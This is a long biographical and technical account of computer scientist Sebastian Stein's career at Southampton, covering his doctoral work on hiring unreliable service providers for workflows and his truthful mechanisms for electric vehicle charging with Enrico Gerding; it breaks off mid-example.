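# Sebastian Stein: career and research in multi-agent systems at the University of Southampton

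## Education, posts, fellowship and present roles

Sebastian Stein is a professor in Electronics and Computer Science at the University of Southampton. He works on multi-agent systems, a branch of artificial intelligence. An agent is a person or piece of software that acts independently to pursue its own goals, and a multi-agent system is one in which several agents interact, often with conflicting goals. Stein took his PhD at Southampton and has worked there ever since. Most of his work there addresses different forms of the same problem, how to make a system work well when self-interested agents may fail to deliver or may lie about what they need.

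An office has one free parking space, and three colleagues want it. The space is worth £8 to Asha, £5 to Ben and £3 to Carla. Each amount is a utility, a number for how much an outcome is worth to an agent. If the office manager gives the space to whoever claims to need it most, all three have a reason to exaggerate. Mechanism design means designing rules for allocation and payment so that self-interested agents act in ways that produce a good overall result.

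One rule that works for the parking space is the Vickrey, or second-price, auction. *From Intelligent Agents to Trustworthy Human-Centred Multiagent Systems* (Divband Soorati, Gerding and colleagues, 2022) gives it as the most famous example of its type. The highest bidder gets the space and pays the highest losing bid. If everyone bids honestly, Asha wins, pays £5 and has a utility of £8 − £5 = £3. Bidding £6 would not help her, since she would still pay £5, and bidding below £5 would lose her the space. Ben could beat her by bidding £9, but he would then pay £8 for something worth £5 to him. A mechanism is truthful if, as here, no agent gains by misreporting its needs or values.

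### Jennings's group

Stein learned about multi-agent systems in the large group that Nick Jennings built at Southampton after moving there from Queen Mary in London in 1999. Going by the dates in Jennings's *Curriculum Vitae* of April 2016, 16 research fellows worked with him at some point in 2007, the year Stein became one, and 31 of his doctoral students graduated between 2000 and 2010 (the earliest had probably started in London).

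Their thesis titles largely reflect the group's interests. Several concern negotiation, in which agents settle terms such as price and warranty by exchanging offers. Others concern bidding in auctions, or how an agent can judge whom to trust from its own dealings and other agents' reports. In 2004 the group won the twentieth-anniversary tournament of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. It also won the first two international competitions on agent reputation and trust, in 2006 and 2007.

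Much of this work was part of large programmes, often with industry. By 2016 Jennings had secured £24.8m for Queen Mary and Southampton, and two programmes on which Stein later worked made up nearly half of it. ALADDIN (2005-11, £5.47m) was for building software agents that learn and act in networks where no central computer holds all the information. The money came from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a UK public funding body, and the defence company BAE Systems. ORCHID (2011-16, £6.47m, from EPSRC) was for working out how people and software agents can act together as teams. Jennings also lists systems that went into operational use, including one for scheduling aircraft engine repairs with Rolls-Royce and one for scheduling BT's workforce.

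In the 2000s the agents researchers belonged to a wider group called Intelligence, Agents, Multimedia, whose initials appear in the number of a technical report that Stein wrote with his supervisors in 2007. Its successor is the Agents, Interaction and Complexity group, where Stein works now. Jennings left for Imperial College London in 2016, but four of the twelve people who signed the group's 2022 account of itself had been his research fellows: Enrico Gerding, Timothy Norman, Sarvapali Ramchurn and Stein.

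### From Warwick to a chair

Dates up to about 2021 come mainly from Stein's *CV*, which ends around then. Stein completed the European Baccalaureate at the European School in Culham in 2000 and an MEng in computer science at the University of Warwick in 2004, with first-class honours and a best-graduate award.

Stein then took his doctorate at Southampton, supervised by Jennings and Terry Payne and funded by EPSRC and BAE Systems. His thesis, *Flexible Service Provisioning in Multi-Agent Systems*, is about how a program should choose among service providers that may fail. He defended it on 28 April 2008. Payne's notice of the viva, *Sebastian Stein defends his PhD Thesis* (University of Liverpool, 2008), lists eleven other publications from the doctorate, the earliest from 2006, so most of the research was in print before the examination. The European association for AI research then shortlisted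 the thesis as one of four for its dissertation award, and according to Jennings it received an honourable mention.

Stein already had a job in the group by the time of his viva. As a research fellow from 2007 to 2010, he worked on ALADDIN and on the Hyperion project, with Rolls-Royce, BT, General Dynamics and QinetiQ as partners. He also led the group's team in RoboCup Rescue, a contest in which software agents respond to a simulated disaster, and the team came second in 2010. In 2011-12 he was a senior research fellow and a named researcher on ORCHID, and he became a lecturer in 2012. Jennings lists him as a research fellow until 2015, which overlaps with the lectureship by three years. Stein's own dates are probably more reliable, and Jennings may have counted the years in which Stein worked on Jennings's projects.

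The lecturer's years, 2012 to 2018, brought the usual mix of duties. Stein taught programming, social computing and a software engineering group project, sat on the faculty's ethics committee and was deputy director of its graduate school. The consultancy work from this period and just after is more telling about where the research was heading:

- BAE Systems gave him three contracts between 2011 and 2013, on defence uses of multi-agent systems.
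- A UK intelligence agency commissioned software in 2014-15 for detecting when people's movements depart from routine.
- Toyota gave him four contracts between 2014 and 2020, on mechanism design for on-demand transport, ridesharing and electric vehicle charging.
- Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory, employed him in 2019 on how people and machines could share the work of a submarine control room.

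Defence remained a customer throughout, but transport and energy became the main subject. An application in these areas, which Gerding collaborated on, won a prize in 2016 at the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS), the field's main conference.

Stein became an associate professor in 2018 and directed the undergraduate computing programmes. By about 2021, five of his doctoral students had graduated and he was supervising eight more. Two of the graduates, Alexandros Zenonos and Nhat Truong, were listed as Jennings's students in April 2016, so Stein seems to have carried on some of the old group's supervision after Jennings went to Imperial. By his own count, Stein had also led or shared in grants worth more than £5m.

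Stein most likely became a professor in 2022, though late 2021 is possible. In November 2020 the university still called him "Dr". An archived staff page, the University of Southampton's *Dr Sebastian Stein*, lists him as an associate professor and includes publications from 2022, but the job title may have been out of date. *Citizen-Centric AI Systems* (Stein, 2022), a set of conference slides, gives his title as "Prof" and cites papers for two other conferences that year as still in press.

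Alongside these posts, Stein has done much unpaid work for his research community. He co-organised a workshop on agents and electronic commerce from 2010 to 2013, handled publicity for AAMAS in 2017 and finance for a conference on human-agent interaction in 2018, and helped with the local organisation of AAMAS in 2021. His later roles have given him more influence over what gets published. According to his *IFAAMAS Board Election Statement*, written in early 2026, he co-chaired the programmes of two other agents conferences, PRIMA in 2024 and DAI in 2025, and helped establish a workshop on citizen-centric multi-agent systems that AAMAS has hosted since 2023. He is also an associate editor of *Royal Society Open Science*.

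### The Turing AI Acceleration Fellowship

Stein was one of 15 researchers at UK universities to receive a Turing AI Acceleration Fellowship, a five-year award from a £20m government scheme that EPSRC ran. The University of Southampton announced his award on 27 November 2020 in *New Turing AI Fellow to put people at the heart of AI*. According to the government page *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships*, the scheme aimed to speed up the careers of promising researchers so that each would be close to a world-leading position by the end of the fellowship. It came between a first round of fellowships in 2019 and another strand for researchers who were already at the top. Stein's project, which had ten industrial partners, was on AI systems that the public can trust.

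The university put the fellowship at £1.4m, close to the scheme's average of £1.33m (£20m shared among 15 people). Stein's CV lists £1.16m. The university may have announced the full cost of the project, while Stein listed only the research council's share. UK research councils normally pay 80% of the full cost and leave the university to find the rest, and 80% of £1.45m is £1.16m. This is a guess from the arithmetic, as neither the university nor Stein has explained the difference.

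Stein dates the fellowship from 2021 to 2025 in both his CV and his 2022 slides. In the slides he also describes it as five years long, which implies that it ran from January 2021 to December 2025. But he still calls himself a UK Turing AI Fellow in his election statement of early 2026, and in November 2026 his team's website listed him as a current fellow and described the team as funded by the fellowship. The University of Southampton's project page lists publications from 2026 but no end date.

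There are two ordinary explanations. Funders often let a project run for some extra months without more money, particularly if it started during the pandemic, and people often keep a fellowship in their biography after the grant has closed. The 2026 publications do not show which explanation is right, because papers regularly appear a year or more after the work. The planned term has ended, and neither the team's website nor the university's project page mentions an extension. It seems more likely than not that the fellowship no longer provides new money, but this evidence is weak.

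### Roles in late 2026

Besides his chair, Stein's main role is leading the Citizen-Centric AI Systems (CCAIS) team, which grew out of the fellowship. Citizen-centric AI is his term for AI systems that treat members of the public as active participants and not only as sources of data. In November 2026 CCAIS listed six postdoctoral researchers, seven PhD students and five research engineers and assistants, as well as academic collaborators such as Gerding. That is a medium-to-large group for one computer science professor, though much smaller than Jennings's was in 2007. The CCAIS team's projects include electric vehicle charging, school admissions and a smart-home assistant, and it runs a monthly online seminar. The team won prizes at AAMAS in 2021 and 2025 for work in this area.

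Stein's profile on the CCAIS website, *Professor Sebastian Stein*, lists three further roles, all related to energy or the environment.

He is a co-investigator on FEVER (Future Electric Vehicle Energy Networks supporting Renewables), whose principal investigator is the electrical engineer Andrew Cruden. FEVER aims to develop a charging station that runs entirely on renewable power with no connection to the grid. Such a station has to store energy on site, and UKRI's project record, *Future Electric Vehicle Energy Networks supporting Renewables (FEVER)*, describes a plan to combine different batteries and supercapacitors and to build two working demonstrators. According to FEVER's *Meet the Team*, Stein leads the AI work for smart charging. This work matters more off the grid because, after several dull, windless days, the station has only its stored energy left and someone has to decide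 which cars get it. The team demonstrated a solar-powered, off-grid charger in 2024 and was still active at the end of January 2026, when it submitted FEVER's *Response to 'Supercharging the EV transition'* (2026) on behalf of researchers at Southampton, Sheffield, Surrey and Portsmouth.

Stein is also one of three co-directors of the university's Low Carbon Comfort Centre of Excellence. According to the University of Southampton's *Low Carbon Comfort Centre*, buildings must stop emitting carbon for heating and other comfort by 2050, but deep renovation of most of them is unlikely. The centre therefore looks for cheaper ways to keep people comfortable. Comfort here includes air quality, light and noise as well as temperature. Stephanie Gauthier leads on how occupants adapt to indoor conditions, Christina Vanderwel on air quality, and Stein on analytic methods for interpreting measurements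 from large numbers of buildings. Gauthier also collaborates with Stein's own team, where at least two PhD students work on buildings.

The last of the three roles is Impact Acceleration Champion at SustAI, a £15m doctoral training centre at Southampton for applying AI to environmental problems. SustAI is to fund 70 four-year PhD studentships over five yearly intakes. Someone in this kind of post normally helps students get their research used outside the university, and Stein's record of industrial contracts is relevant experience for that.

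Stein most recently sought a seat on the board of IFAAMAS, the foundation behind the AAMAS conference, standing in a March 2026 election for nine seats, a third of the board. His CCAIS profile in late 2026 lists no board seat. In his election statement, he argued that other AI researchers now use "agentic" and even "multi-agent systems" to mean systems built on large language models, and often ignore decades of work on coordination, negotiation and mechanism design. He also wanted to win back the top grade that AAMAS had recently lost in CORE, an international ranking of computer science conferences, and to bring more people from industry and government to the conference.

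## Doctoral research: choosing unreliable services for a workflow

The program in Stein's thesis buys services over a network from other organisations, such as time on a supercomputer or a search of a gene database. Suppose it needs one job done and each provider fails 70% of the time. Hiring one gives it a 30% chance of success. If it hires three at once, all three fail with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so at least one delivers 65.7% of the time. But the program then pays three fees, and whether that is sensible depends on how much the job is worth.

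Choosing providers is harder when the job is part of a workflow, a set of tasks in which some must finish before others can start. Provisioning means choosing which providers will carry out which tasks. Stein (2008), in *Flexible Service Provisioning in Multi-Agent Systems*, considered a buyer that earns a reward only if the whole workflow finishes. The buyer gets the full reward up to a deadline, after which the reward shrinks steadily to zero. It pays every provider it hires, including those that fail.

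A provider that has crashed or dropped the job also sends no message, so the buyer cannot tell whether it has failed or is just slow. Stein chose this case partly because it is harder than one with error messages, so a buyer that receives them should do at least as well. Small risks also add up over a long workflow. If 100 tasks each go to a provider that is 99% reliable, the workflow has less than a 37% chance of finishing.

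### Providers as self-interested agents

In the early 2000s, researchers working on web services concentrated on common formats that would let one organisation's program find and call another's. They generally treated a remote service like a procedure inside the buyer's program, which runs whenever the program calls it. Stein argued that this was unrealistic for providers with interests of their own. The owner of a supercomputer may sell time on it, then withdraw the offer without warning because its own department needs the machine. Another provider may drop a job when a better customer turns up. *An Effective Strategy for the Flexible Provisioning of Service Workflows* (Stein, Payne and Jennings, 2007) criticises most earlier work for the same reason.

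Some researchers already scored providers on cost, speed and reliability and picked the best one for each task, and a few of their methods made a new plan after a failure. MAGNET, a system for automated contracting, even calculated expected utilities, much as Stein would later do. But these methods did not plan in advance for a provider's failure. They did not deliberately leave time in the schedule for a second attempt, and they had no good way to decide when to use several providers at once for the same task.

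Stein's basic model represents a provider's self-interest only as a price and a probability of failure, and the algorithm treats a provider that abandons a buyer exactly like one that has a power cut. Self-interest explains why the buyer has to pay and why it should expect failures to be common, but the providers do not act strategically. Stein left the case in which they may lie about their costs to later work.

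### The algorithm

The basic version appeared in 2006, in *Flexible Provisioning of Service Workflows* (Stein, Jennings and Payne). In it, the buyer cannot tell individual providers apart. For each type of service, it knows only how many providers there are, what they charge, how often they fail and how long the successful ones take. Stein thought this was realistic for open systems, where providers come and go and may change identity.

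The buyer sets two numbers for each task: *n*, how many providers to hire in parallel, and *w*, how long to wait before giving up on them and hiring *n* more. It goes on hiring until one provider delivers or there are none left. The algorithm finds good values as follows:

1. It picks *n* and *w* at random for every task.
2. It estimates each task's chance of success, cost and duration.
3. It combines these into an estimated utility for the whole workflow.
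4. It tries raising and lowering *n* and *w* for each task, by one and by random amounts, and keeps the single change that helps most. It repeats this until no change it tries gives an improvement. This method is called hill-climbing.
5. If the final plan still has no positive utility, the buyer abandons the workflow before spending anything.

The chance that a task eventually succeeds is

p = 1 − (1 − (1 − f)D(w))ᵛ

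Here *f* is the probability that a provider fails, *D(w)* is the probability that a provider that succeeds does so within the waiting time *w*, and *v* is the number of providers available. So (1 − *f*)*D(w)* is the chance that one provider delivers before the buyer gives up on it. Subtracting this from one gives the chance that it does not, and raising the result to the power *v* gives the chance that no provider does.

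The number of providers hired in parallel, *n*, does not appear in the formula because the buyer will try all *v* providers if it has to, whether together or in turn. However, *n* does affect cost and time. If each provider charges *c*, a whole batch of *n* fails with probability *F*, and *v* divides evenly into *m* batches, the expected cost of the task is nc(1 − Fᵐ)/(1 − F). Large batches finish the task sooner, but the buyer often pays for providers it did not need.

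The estimated utility of the workflow is its expected reward minus its expected cost:

U = P(A × R + L × r) − C

*P* is the chance that every task succeeds, which is the product of all the values of *p*. *A* is the chance that a completed workflow is on time, and *R* is the full reward. *L* is the chance that a completed workflow is late but still earns something, and *r* is the reward at the average finishing time in that case. *C* is the expected cost, with each task's cost weighted by the chance that the workflow reaches it.

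The difficult part is working out *A* and *L*, since no efficient method exists for calculating exactly when a workflow of uncertain tasks will finish. Stein used an approximation from project planning. The algorithm finds the chain of dependent tasks with the longest total expected time, adds up the averages and variances along it, and treats the total time as normally distributed. This is fast. On a 3GHz Pentium 4, the algorithm typically planned a 10-task workflow within 250 milliseconds and a 50-task one within five seconds. But it ignores the possibility that a task off the longest chain will delay the workflow, so the estimates tend to be a little optimistic.

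### A gene workflow

The thesis illustrates this with a scientist who has sequenced a bacterial gene and wants to see the shape of its protein. The workflow has nine tasks. It cleans up and assembles the sequence, then splits into two branches. One searches for known proteins that resemble the new one, looks up the closest match and renders an image of it. The other translates the gene, simulates how the protein folds and renders the result. The last task prints both images. The results are worth $150 within four hours and lose $1 of value for every minute after that.

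| | Random first plan | Final plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that every task succeeds | 0.26 | 0.998 |
| Chance of being on time, if completed | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Expected reward | $34.30 | $140.79 |
| Expected cost | $175.25 | $77.66 |
| Estimated utility | −$140.94 | $63.13 |

The first plan would cost more than the scientist could earn. Its low chance of success comes almost entirely from the folding task, which has only five possible providers and takes 90 minutes on average. Given the success formula, the random plan must have allowed each provider only about 29 minutes, so it would have given up on nearly all the providers that were going to succeed.

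The first plan for one of the two rendering tasks has a milder form of the same mistake. A rendering job also takes 90 minutes on average, and the plan stopped waiting after 94 minutes. It therefore discarded many good providers shortly before they finished, and the task had an expected cost of $17.98 and took 155 minutes on average. The final plan uses a more suitable waiting time, which reduces these to $11.11 and 110 minutes. That cost is close to the lowest possible, since a $10 provider that succeeds 90% of the time costs $11.11 per success.

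The final plan treats the two rendering tasks differently, although they use the same service. The branch with the slow folding simulation uses two renderers in parallel, which costs $20.22 and cuts the average time to 84 minutes. The other branch has time to spare, so it uses one. When Stein made the job urgent, with $1,000 for finishing within 150 minutes and $20 lost for each minute after that, the algorithm assigned five parallel renderers to the slow branch. The total expected cost rose to $167.35, but the estimated utility was $762.22.

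### Differing providers and advance contracts

In 2007, Stein, Jennings and Payne extended the algorithm to providers of differing quality. The plan for a task becomes a timetable, which lists particular providers and when to hire each one if the task is still unfinished. In one example from Stein, the buyer starts with three providers that charge 5 each and fail 80% of the time. After 15 time steps it adds one that charges 10 and fails 60% of the time, and after 40 steps it adds two more like it. After 70 steps it hires a provider that charges 25 and fails 10% of the time. Hiring all seven would cost 70, but the buyer often succeeds before then, so the expected cost is 32.05 for a 99% chance of success. Unlike in the basic version, the buyer also accepts late answers from providers it had stopped waiting for.

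With two more grades of provider for each service, the estimated utility of the gene workflow rises from $63.13 to $73.25. A simpler method would probably achieve part of that gain too, because it would also have more providers to choose from.

*Flexible Service Provisioning with Advance Agreements* (Stein, Jennings and Payne, 2008) considers a market in which the buyer pays a reservation fee when it books a service and the rest when the work starts. Booking the whole workflow at the outset secures a tight schedule, but if an early task fails or overruns, the buyer may lose the reservation fees for all later tasks. The paper's algorithm therefore books only part of the workflow at a time and revises its plan at every time step.

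The plan includes fallbacks for each task in case earlier tasks run late, nobody is offering the service, or the hired providers fail. It also caps the risk that a booked slot will come up before the earlier tasks are done. The algorithm booked an average of 47 time steps ahead in markets where early bookings brought the largest discounts and the most reliable service, and 6 steps ahead where last-minute deals did. *Robust Execution of Service Workflows Using Redundancy and Advance Reservations* (Stein, Payne and Jennings), a later journal paper, aims this research at business processes that span several organisations.

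### Simulations

To test the basic algorithm, Stein simulated workflows of ten tasks in a row, with 1,000 providers for each task. Every provider charged 10 and took 20 time units on average. A workflow was worth 1,000 if it finished within 400 time units and lost 10 per unit after that. He varied the failure rate from 0 to 100% in steps of one percentage point and ran each strategy 1,000 times at each step. These are the averages over all failure rates:

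| Strategy | Average profit | Workflows completed |
|---|---|---|
| One random provider per task | 65 | 9.5% |
| One at a time, replaced after 100 time units | 142 | 25.8% |
| Two in parallel | 178 | 27.2% |
| Six in parallel | 180 | 62.6% |
| One at a time, replaced after 30 time units | 217 | 43.9% |
| Stein's algorithm | 524 | 79.5% |

The algorithm earned eight times as much as the strategy of hiring one random provider, which Stein took to represent most current practice. That strategy is a weak baseline because it never retries a failed task, so when providers fail 30% of the time, it completes ten tasks in a row less than 3% of the time. The algorithm earned 2.4 times as much as the best fixed rule in the table. It completed almost every workflow until the failure rate reached about 80%, and beyond that it declined them all as unprofitable.

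The table has no fixed rule that combines parallel hiring with replacement, which would be the algorithm's closest rival. Stein did test such a rule in his experiments with differing providers. Its best setting was three providers and a 60-step wait when none failed, but eight providers and a 30-step wait at a 60% failure rate. A person could probably do quite well with a fixed rule, but would have to keep retuning it as conditions changed. The need for retuning seems a better argument for the algorithm than the eightfold gain.

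The algorithm also comes close to the best possible result. On a three-task workflow, where Stein could calculate the optimum, it earned 98.2% of it. For ten-task workflows he could only approximate the optimum, by calculating utility exactly and searching for much longer, and the algorithm earned 512 against 516. Across the whole thesis, Stein reports results of at least 87% of the optimum.

The experiments with advance contracts used stronger benchmarks. Stein and colleagues compared their algorithm with three methods based on existing literature, each of which hires a single provider per task. The first chooses providers task by task, the second books the whole workflow at the start, and the third does the same as the second but rebooks after failures. Each workflow had eight tasks and a maximum reward of 2,000.

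The paper's headline gain in utility, up to 27-fold, comes from one setting, in which providers fail 60% of the time and refund their fees when they do. The algorithm made an average profit of 930.86 there, against 34.34 for the best of the three rivals. The ratio is so high mainly because that rival barely broke even. Averaged over all the failure rates tested, the algorithm made nearly twice as much as the best rival with refunds (901 against 474) and nearly three times as much without them (612 against 212).

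It did not always perform best. Without refunds, it made a small loss when providers defaulted 70% of the time, which Stein and colleagues attribute to its optimistic estimates. Booking everything at the start outperformed it in markets that very strongly favoured early booking.

### Assumptions

Hiring several providers helps only if they do not all fail together. If three providers run in one data centre and fail only when it does, which happens 70% of the time, hiring all three gives the same 30% chance of success as hiring one. Stein assumed that failures are independent, arguing that providers in large systems use separate machines and different software. He conceded that two providers might rely on the same third service or catch the same virus. Elsewhere in the thesis, he also suggests that many providers may share one implementation, which seems to conflict with his argument.

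The buyer also needs accurate figures for how often providers fail and how long they take. Stein expected these to come from experts or from a trusted service that pools records of past dealings, and he treated learning them as a separate field of research. His tests suggested that moderate errors in the figures do little harm. But he did not account for the resources needed to collect the data, which could be considerable in the open, fast-changing systems he had in mind. In the experiments with advance contracts, the buyer knew the true odds for every offer and had already observed the market 2,000 times.

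A third assumption is that the buyer can tell a correct result from a wrong one. Stein argued that many problems are hard to solve but easy to check, and he planned to relax the assumption later. The result in his own example is harder to check, because the folding service looks for the shape in which a protein has the least energy. A buyer can calculate the energy of the shape it receives but cannot easily confirm that no other shape has less, so a self-interested provider could save money by stopping the search early.

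Finally, all the evidence comes from simulation. Stein argued that a mathematical analysis would be intractable, that he had checked some of the simplest cases analytically, and that other settings gave the same broad trends. This is a good reason to prefer simulation to proof, but it does not replace a trial with real providers. The simulated providers fail independently and never return a wrong answer, so the experiments could not show how much worse the algorithm would perform if real providers behaved differently.

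## Incentives for electric vehicle charging and the work with Enrico Gerding

The buyer in Stein's thesis knew what every provider charged and how often it failed. In a real market, much of this information would come from the providers themselves, who may gain by lying. After his doctorate, Stein began working on this problem with Enrico Gerding, who co-wrote all the papers described below. Gerding completed a PhD at CWI, the Dutch national research centre for mathematics and computer science, in 2004 and has worked at Southampton since 2007. His interests include algorithmic game theory, which combines the study of strategic behaviour with the study of what computers can calculate efficiently. According to the University of Southampton staff page *Professor Enrico Gerding*, he now heads the Agents, Interaction and Complexity group and directs SustAI.

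### Paying providers to be honest

*Algorithms and mechanisms for procuring services with uncertain durations using redundancy* (Stein, Gerding and colleagues, 2011) considers a buyer with one job and a strict deadline. As in the thesis, the buyer can hire several providers for the same job, at the same time or one after another. A provider may overstate its costs to get a higher payment, or exaggerate its speed to get hired.

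If the buyer already knows how fast the providers are, it can use a version of the second-price auction. It announces a number *k*, considers only the *k* cheapest providers, and pays each one it hires the price asked by the cheapest provider outside that group. Suppose four providers ask for £2, £3, £5 and £8, and *k* is two. The buyer then pays £5 to each of the first two that it hires. As with the parking space, a provider's own price affects whether it can be hired but not how much it is paid, so it has no reason to lie.

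The buyer must choose *k* before it sees any prices, and a bad choice can leave it with only 25% of the best possible utility. An alternative is to pair the providers at random. The cheaper one in each pair becomes a candidate and, if hired, receives the price the other asked.

Lies about speed are harder to prevent. The usual tool is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, a generalisation of the second-price auction that pays each provider according to what it adds for everyone else. Suppose a job is worth £10 and there is time for only one attempt. Provider A succeeds 90% of the time and provider B 80%, and the work costs each of them £5. Hiring A gives an expected gain of £9 − £5 = £4, and hiring B £8 − £5 = £3. Hiring both would cost more than the expected value of the result.

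The VCG payment to A is £9 − £3 = £6, the expected value of its work minus what the buyer could have gained without A. But if A claims to succeed 99% of the time, the payment rises to £6.90 for the same work.

The paper's solution is to set the payment after the result is known. A receives £10 − £3 = £7 if it finishes on time and pays the buyer £3 if it does not. A's true success rate is 90%, so it receives £6 on average, whatever rate it claimed. B also cannot gain by exaggerating. If it claimed 99% and took the job from A, it would receive £6 for a success and pay £4 for a failure. Its true success rate is 80%, so it would receive £4 on average, which is £1 less than the work costs.

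Stein and colleagues compared these rules in simulations, with the best result under full information as 100%:

| Payment rule | What providers could lie about | Buyer's utility | Total value to buyer and providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-cheapest price, with the best *k* | Cost | 86% | 94% |
| Random pairs | Cost | 77% | 87% |
| Payment by result | Cost and speed | 86% | 100% |

Payment by result always led to the best choice of providers, but they kept about 14% of the value as profit. It also has two practical weaknesses. A provider does best by being honest only if the others are honest too, and it has to accept the risk of a loss. In the example, A would lose £8 after a failure, and a small firm might well refuse such terms.

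The paper also tests what happens when providers tend to be slow on the same jobs, a possibility the thesis excluded by assumption. When their speeds were independent, hiring several could raise the buyer's expected gain from 36% of the job's value to 83%. In the same settings, hiring several gained nothing when the job's difficulty affected all of them equally. But it helped by 24% on average when most jobs were easy and a few were very hard, because the buyer could try a cheap provider first and bring in a fast one if the job turned out to be hard.

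### Leaving power unallocated

An electric car can draw up to three times the maximum demand of a typical home. If everyone on a street plugs in after work, they may overload the local transformer. Cheap night tariffs shift some of the demand, but they aren't based on how much a particular transformer can carry. A central scheduler could account for that limit, but if it favours cars that leave early or have far to go, drivers have a reason to claim early starts and long trips.

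*Online Mechanism Design for Electric Vehicle Charging*, by Gerding, Robu and colleagues (2011), proposes an auction that allocates power hour by hour without forecasting which cars will arrive later. It is designed for plug-in hybrids, which can also run on petrol. A driver's software agent reports when the car is available and how much each further hour of charging is worth. These values never rise from one hour to the next, because the driver is most likely to use the first few miles of charge. Drivers can plug in late or unplug early, but they cannot report a car as available when it is not.

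The obvious rule is a greedy one that gives each hour's power to the cars whose drivers value their next hour of charging most. For example, three drivers want to use a charger that serves one car at a time. Asha is there for two hours and values her first hour of charging at £10 and her second at £4. Ben is there only for the first hour and would pay £5. Carla is there only for the second and would pay £2. The greedy rule gives Asha both hours.

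No set of payments makes this rule truthful. Asha must pay at least £5 + £2 = £7 for both hours, because at a lower price somebody could profit by bidding more than the power was worth to them. But a single hour can cost at most £2, because a driver in Asha's position who valued it at slightly over £2 would win it from Carla with an honest bid and lose money at a higher price. So Asha gains at most £14 − £7 = £7 from two hours and at least £10 − £2 = £8 from one, and she does better by pretending she has no use for the second.

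Gerding and colleagues fix this by sometimes leaving power unallocated, which they call burning it, although it stays available for other uses on the grid. For each hour that Asha is plugged in, the mechanism calculates the lowest bid that would have won without her, here £5 and £2. It sorts these from lowest to highest to set her prices, so her first hour of charging costs £2 and her second £5. She does not get the second hour because it is worth only £4 to her. She pays £2 and gains £8 without having to lie. Carla cannot have the power either, because she would have to beat Asha's £4. Removing the incentive to lie reduces the total value from £14 to £10 in this example.

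The same argument works with any number of cars. A driver's prices depend only on other people's bids, so reporting a false value cannot lower them. Each additional hour of charging has a higher price and a lower value to the driver, so the mechanism allocates as many hours as the driver would want at those prices. Plugging in late or unplugging early only removes prices from the list, possibly including the lowest.

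The mechanism can also postpone any burning until a car leaves. Suppose Asha and Carla both stay for a third hour. Without Asha, Carla would have charged in the second hour and nobody would have wanted the third, so Asha's list gains a price of £0. Her second hour of charging now costs £2, and she can keep it. Carla charges in the third hour, and the total value is £16. If the mechanism had burned the second hour's power immediately, Asha would have charged in the third hour instead and the total would have been £14. However, postponing the burning sometimes means draining a battery just as the driver wants to leave, which may be impractical.

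To test both versions, the researchers simulated neighbourhoods of 30 and 200 homes. The transformers could charge only a couple of cars at once in the small neighbourhood and up to 16 in the large one. The driving and charging data came from CABLED, a trial that had lent 25 electric vehicles to members of the public in Coventry and Birmingham. The researchers valued each charge by the petrol it was likely to save.

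Both versions achieved at least 95% of the best possible value, although for more than 30 cars they were compared with a good scheduling rule because the true optimum took too long to calculate. They beat a fixed price by almost 10% in the small neighbourhood and by up to 5% in the large one. This is a strong result because the researchers used the best fixed price for each setting, having tried every price in steps of a penny. In the small neighbourhood, up to 14 owners could each save at least £1 a day on fuel, compared with 10 if the power went to cars at random. The version that waited until departure typically burned only 1-2% of the allocated power. The version that burned power immediately wasted more, and its calculations were too slow to test it fully beyond 15 cars.

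Robu, Stein and colleagues extended the approach to cars with different charging speeds, which drivers might also misreport.

### Committing to a car in advance

The driver of a purely electric car may need a certain amount of charge to get to work, and anything less may be useless. Stein, Gerding and colleagues (2012) designed a mechanism for charging such cars in *A Model-Based Online Mechanism with Pre-Commitment*. Each driver reports an arrival and departure time, a maximum charging speed, the amount of electricity needed and what that amount is worth to them.

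This mechanism does use forecasts. It draws 20 possible futures from past data, makes a plan for each one, and accepts a car if at least half of the plans include it. The researchers adapted this voting method from an existing algorithm called Consensus, which in its original form can disadvantage patient drivers.

Suppose again that a charger can serve one car at a time, and each car needs an hour. Dan values his charge at £1 and must leave after the first hour. Ella values hers at £100 and can wait until the end of the second. No other cars are expected, so the algorithm charges Dan's first. Farid then arrives unexpectedly and values a charge in the second hour at £200, so he gets that hour and Ella gets nothing. If Ella had claimed that she also had to leave after the first hour, she would have beaten Dan, paid £1 and gained £99.

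An older remedy was to cancel any allocation that might have rewarded a lie, but this wastes electricity and requires the computer to check many possible lies. Stein and colleagues' mechanism instead guarantees Ella her charge by her departure time once it accepts her, but leaves the timing of delivery flexible, so she has no reason to hide how long she can wait.

They also had to stop drivers from gaining by plugging in late, when the vote happened to favour them. The mechanism therefore repeats the vote whenever a predicted car's arrival time passes, and it fixes part of the schedule between votes. A driver pays the lowest value they could have reported and still received the charge.

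Commitments can reduce the total value. In the example, Farid now gets no power, and the total is £101 instead of £201. Without a good forecast, the mechanism will commit power to people like Dan and have none left for people like Farid.

The simulations support this. They covered a neighbourhood of 50 homes with up to 100 cars, again using the CABLED data. Some drivers would pay only about the normal price of electricity, while others had to travel and would pay roughly the price of a taxi.

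| Method | Truthful? | Share of the best possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments with forecasts | Yes | 92-97% |
| Greedy scheduling or Consensus, without commitments | No | About 93% |
| Commitments without forecasts | Yes | Below 35% at worst |
| Equal sharing of power | Drivers report nothing | 5-10% at high demand |

Equal sharing scored low partly because it leaves many cars partly charged, and a car with even 90% of the charge its driver requested counted as worthless. The comparison with methods that simply trust drivers is more informative, and the truthful mechanism performed almost as well as they did. But its forecasts came from the same data as the simulated arrivals, so they were as good as statistical forecasts can be. The mechanism also knew the future supply of electricity. With worse forecasts, its results would probably move towards those of a mechanism that makes commitments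 without forecasts.

Hayakawa, Gerding and Stein (2018) later looked for simpler rules, studying truthful mechanisms that work by setting prices and never cancel an allocation. First come, first served performed well when supply was very tight or when the operator could reliably estimate future electricity costs. A mechanism that responded to events did very well when those estimates were very uncertain and supply was less tight.

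### Do real drivers bid like this?

A truthful mechanism removes the reason to lie, but it does not help drivers who do not know what electricity is worth to them. Stein, Gerding and colleagues, in *Evaluating Market User Interfaces for Electric Vehicle Charging using Bid2Charge*, show how hard this can be with an example of three possible journeys:

- Going to work is certain, is worth $20 and takes 5 kWh.
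- Going to the gym has a 50% chance of being possible, is worth $5 and takes 4 kWh.
- An emergency visit to a customer has a 5% chance of coming up, is worth $200 and takes 7 kWh.

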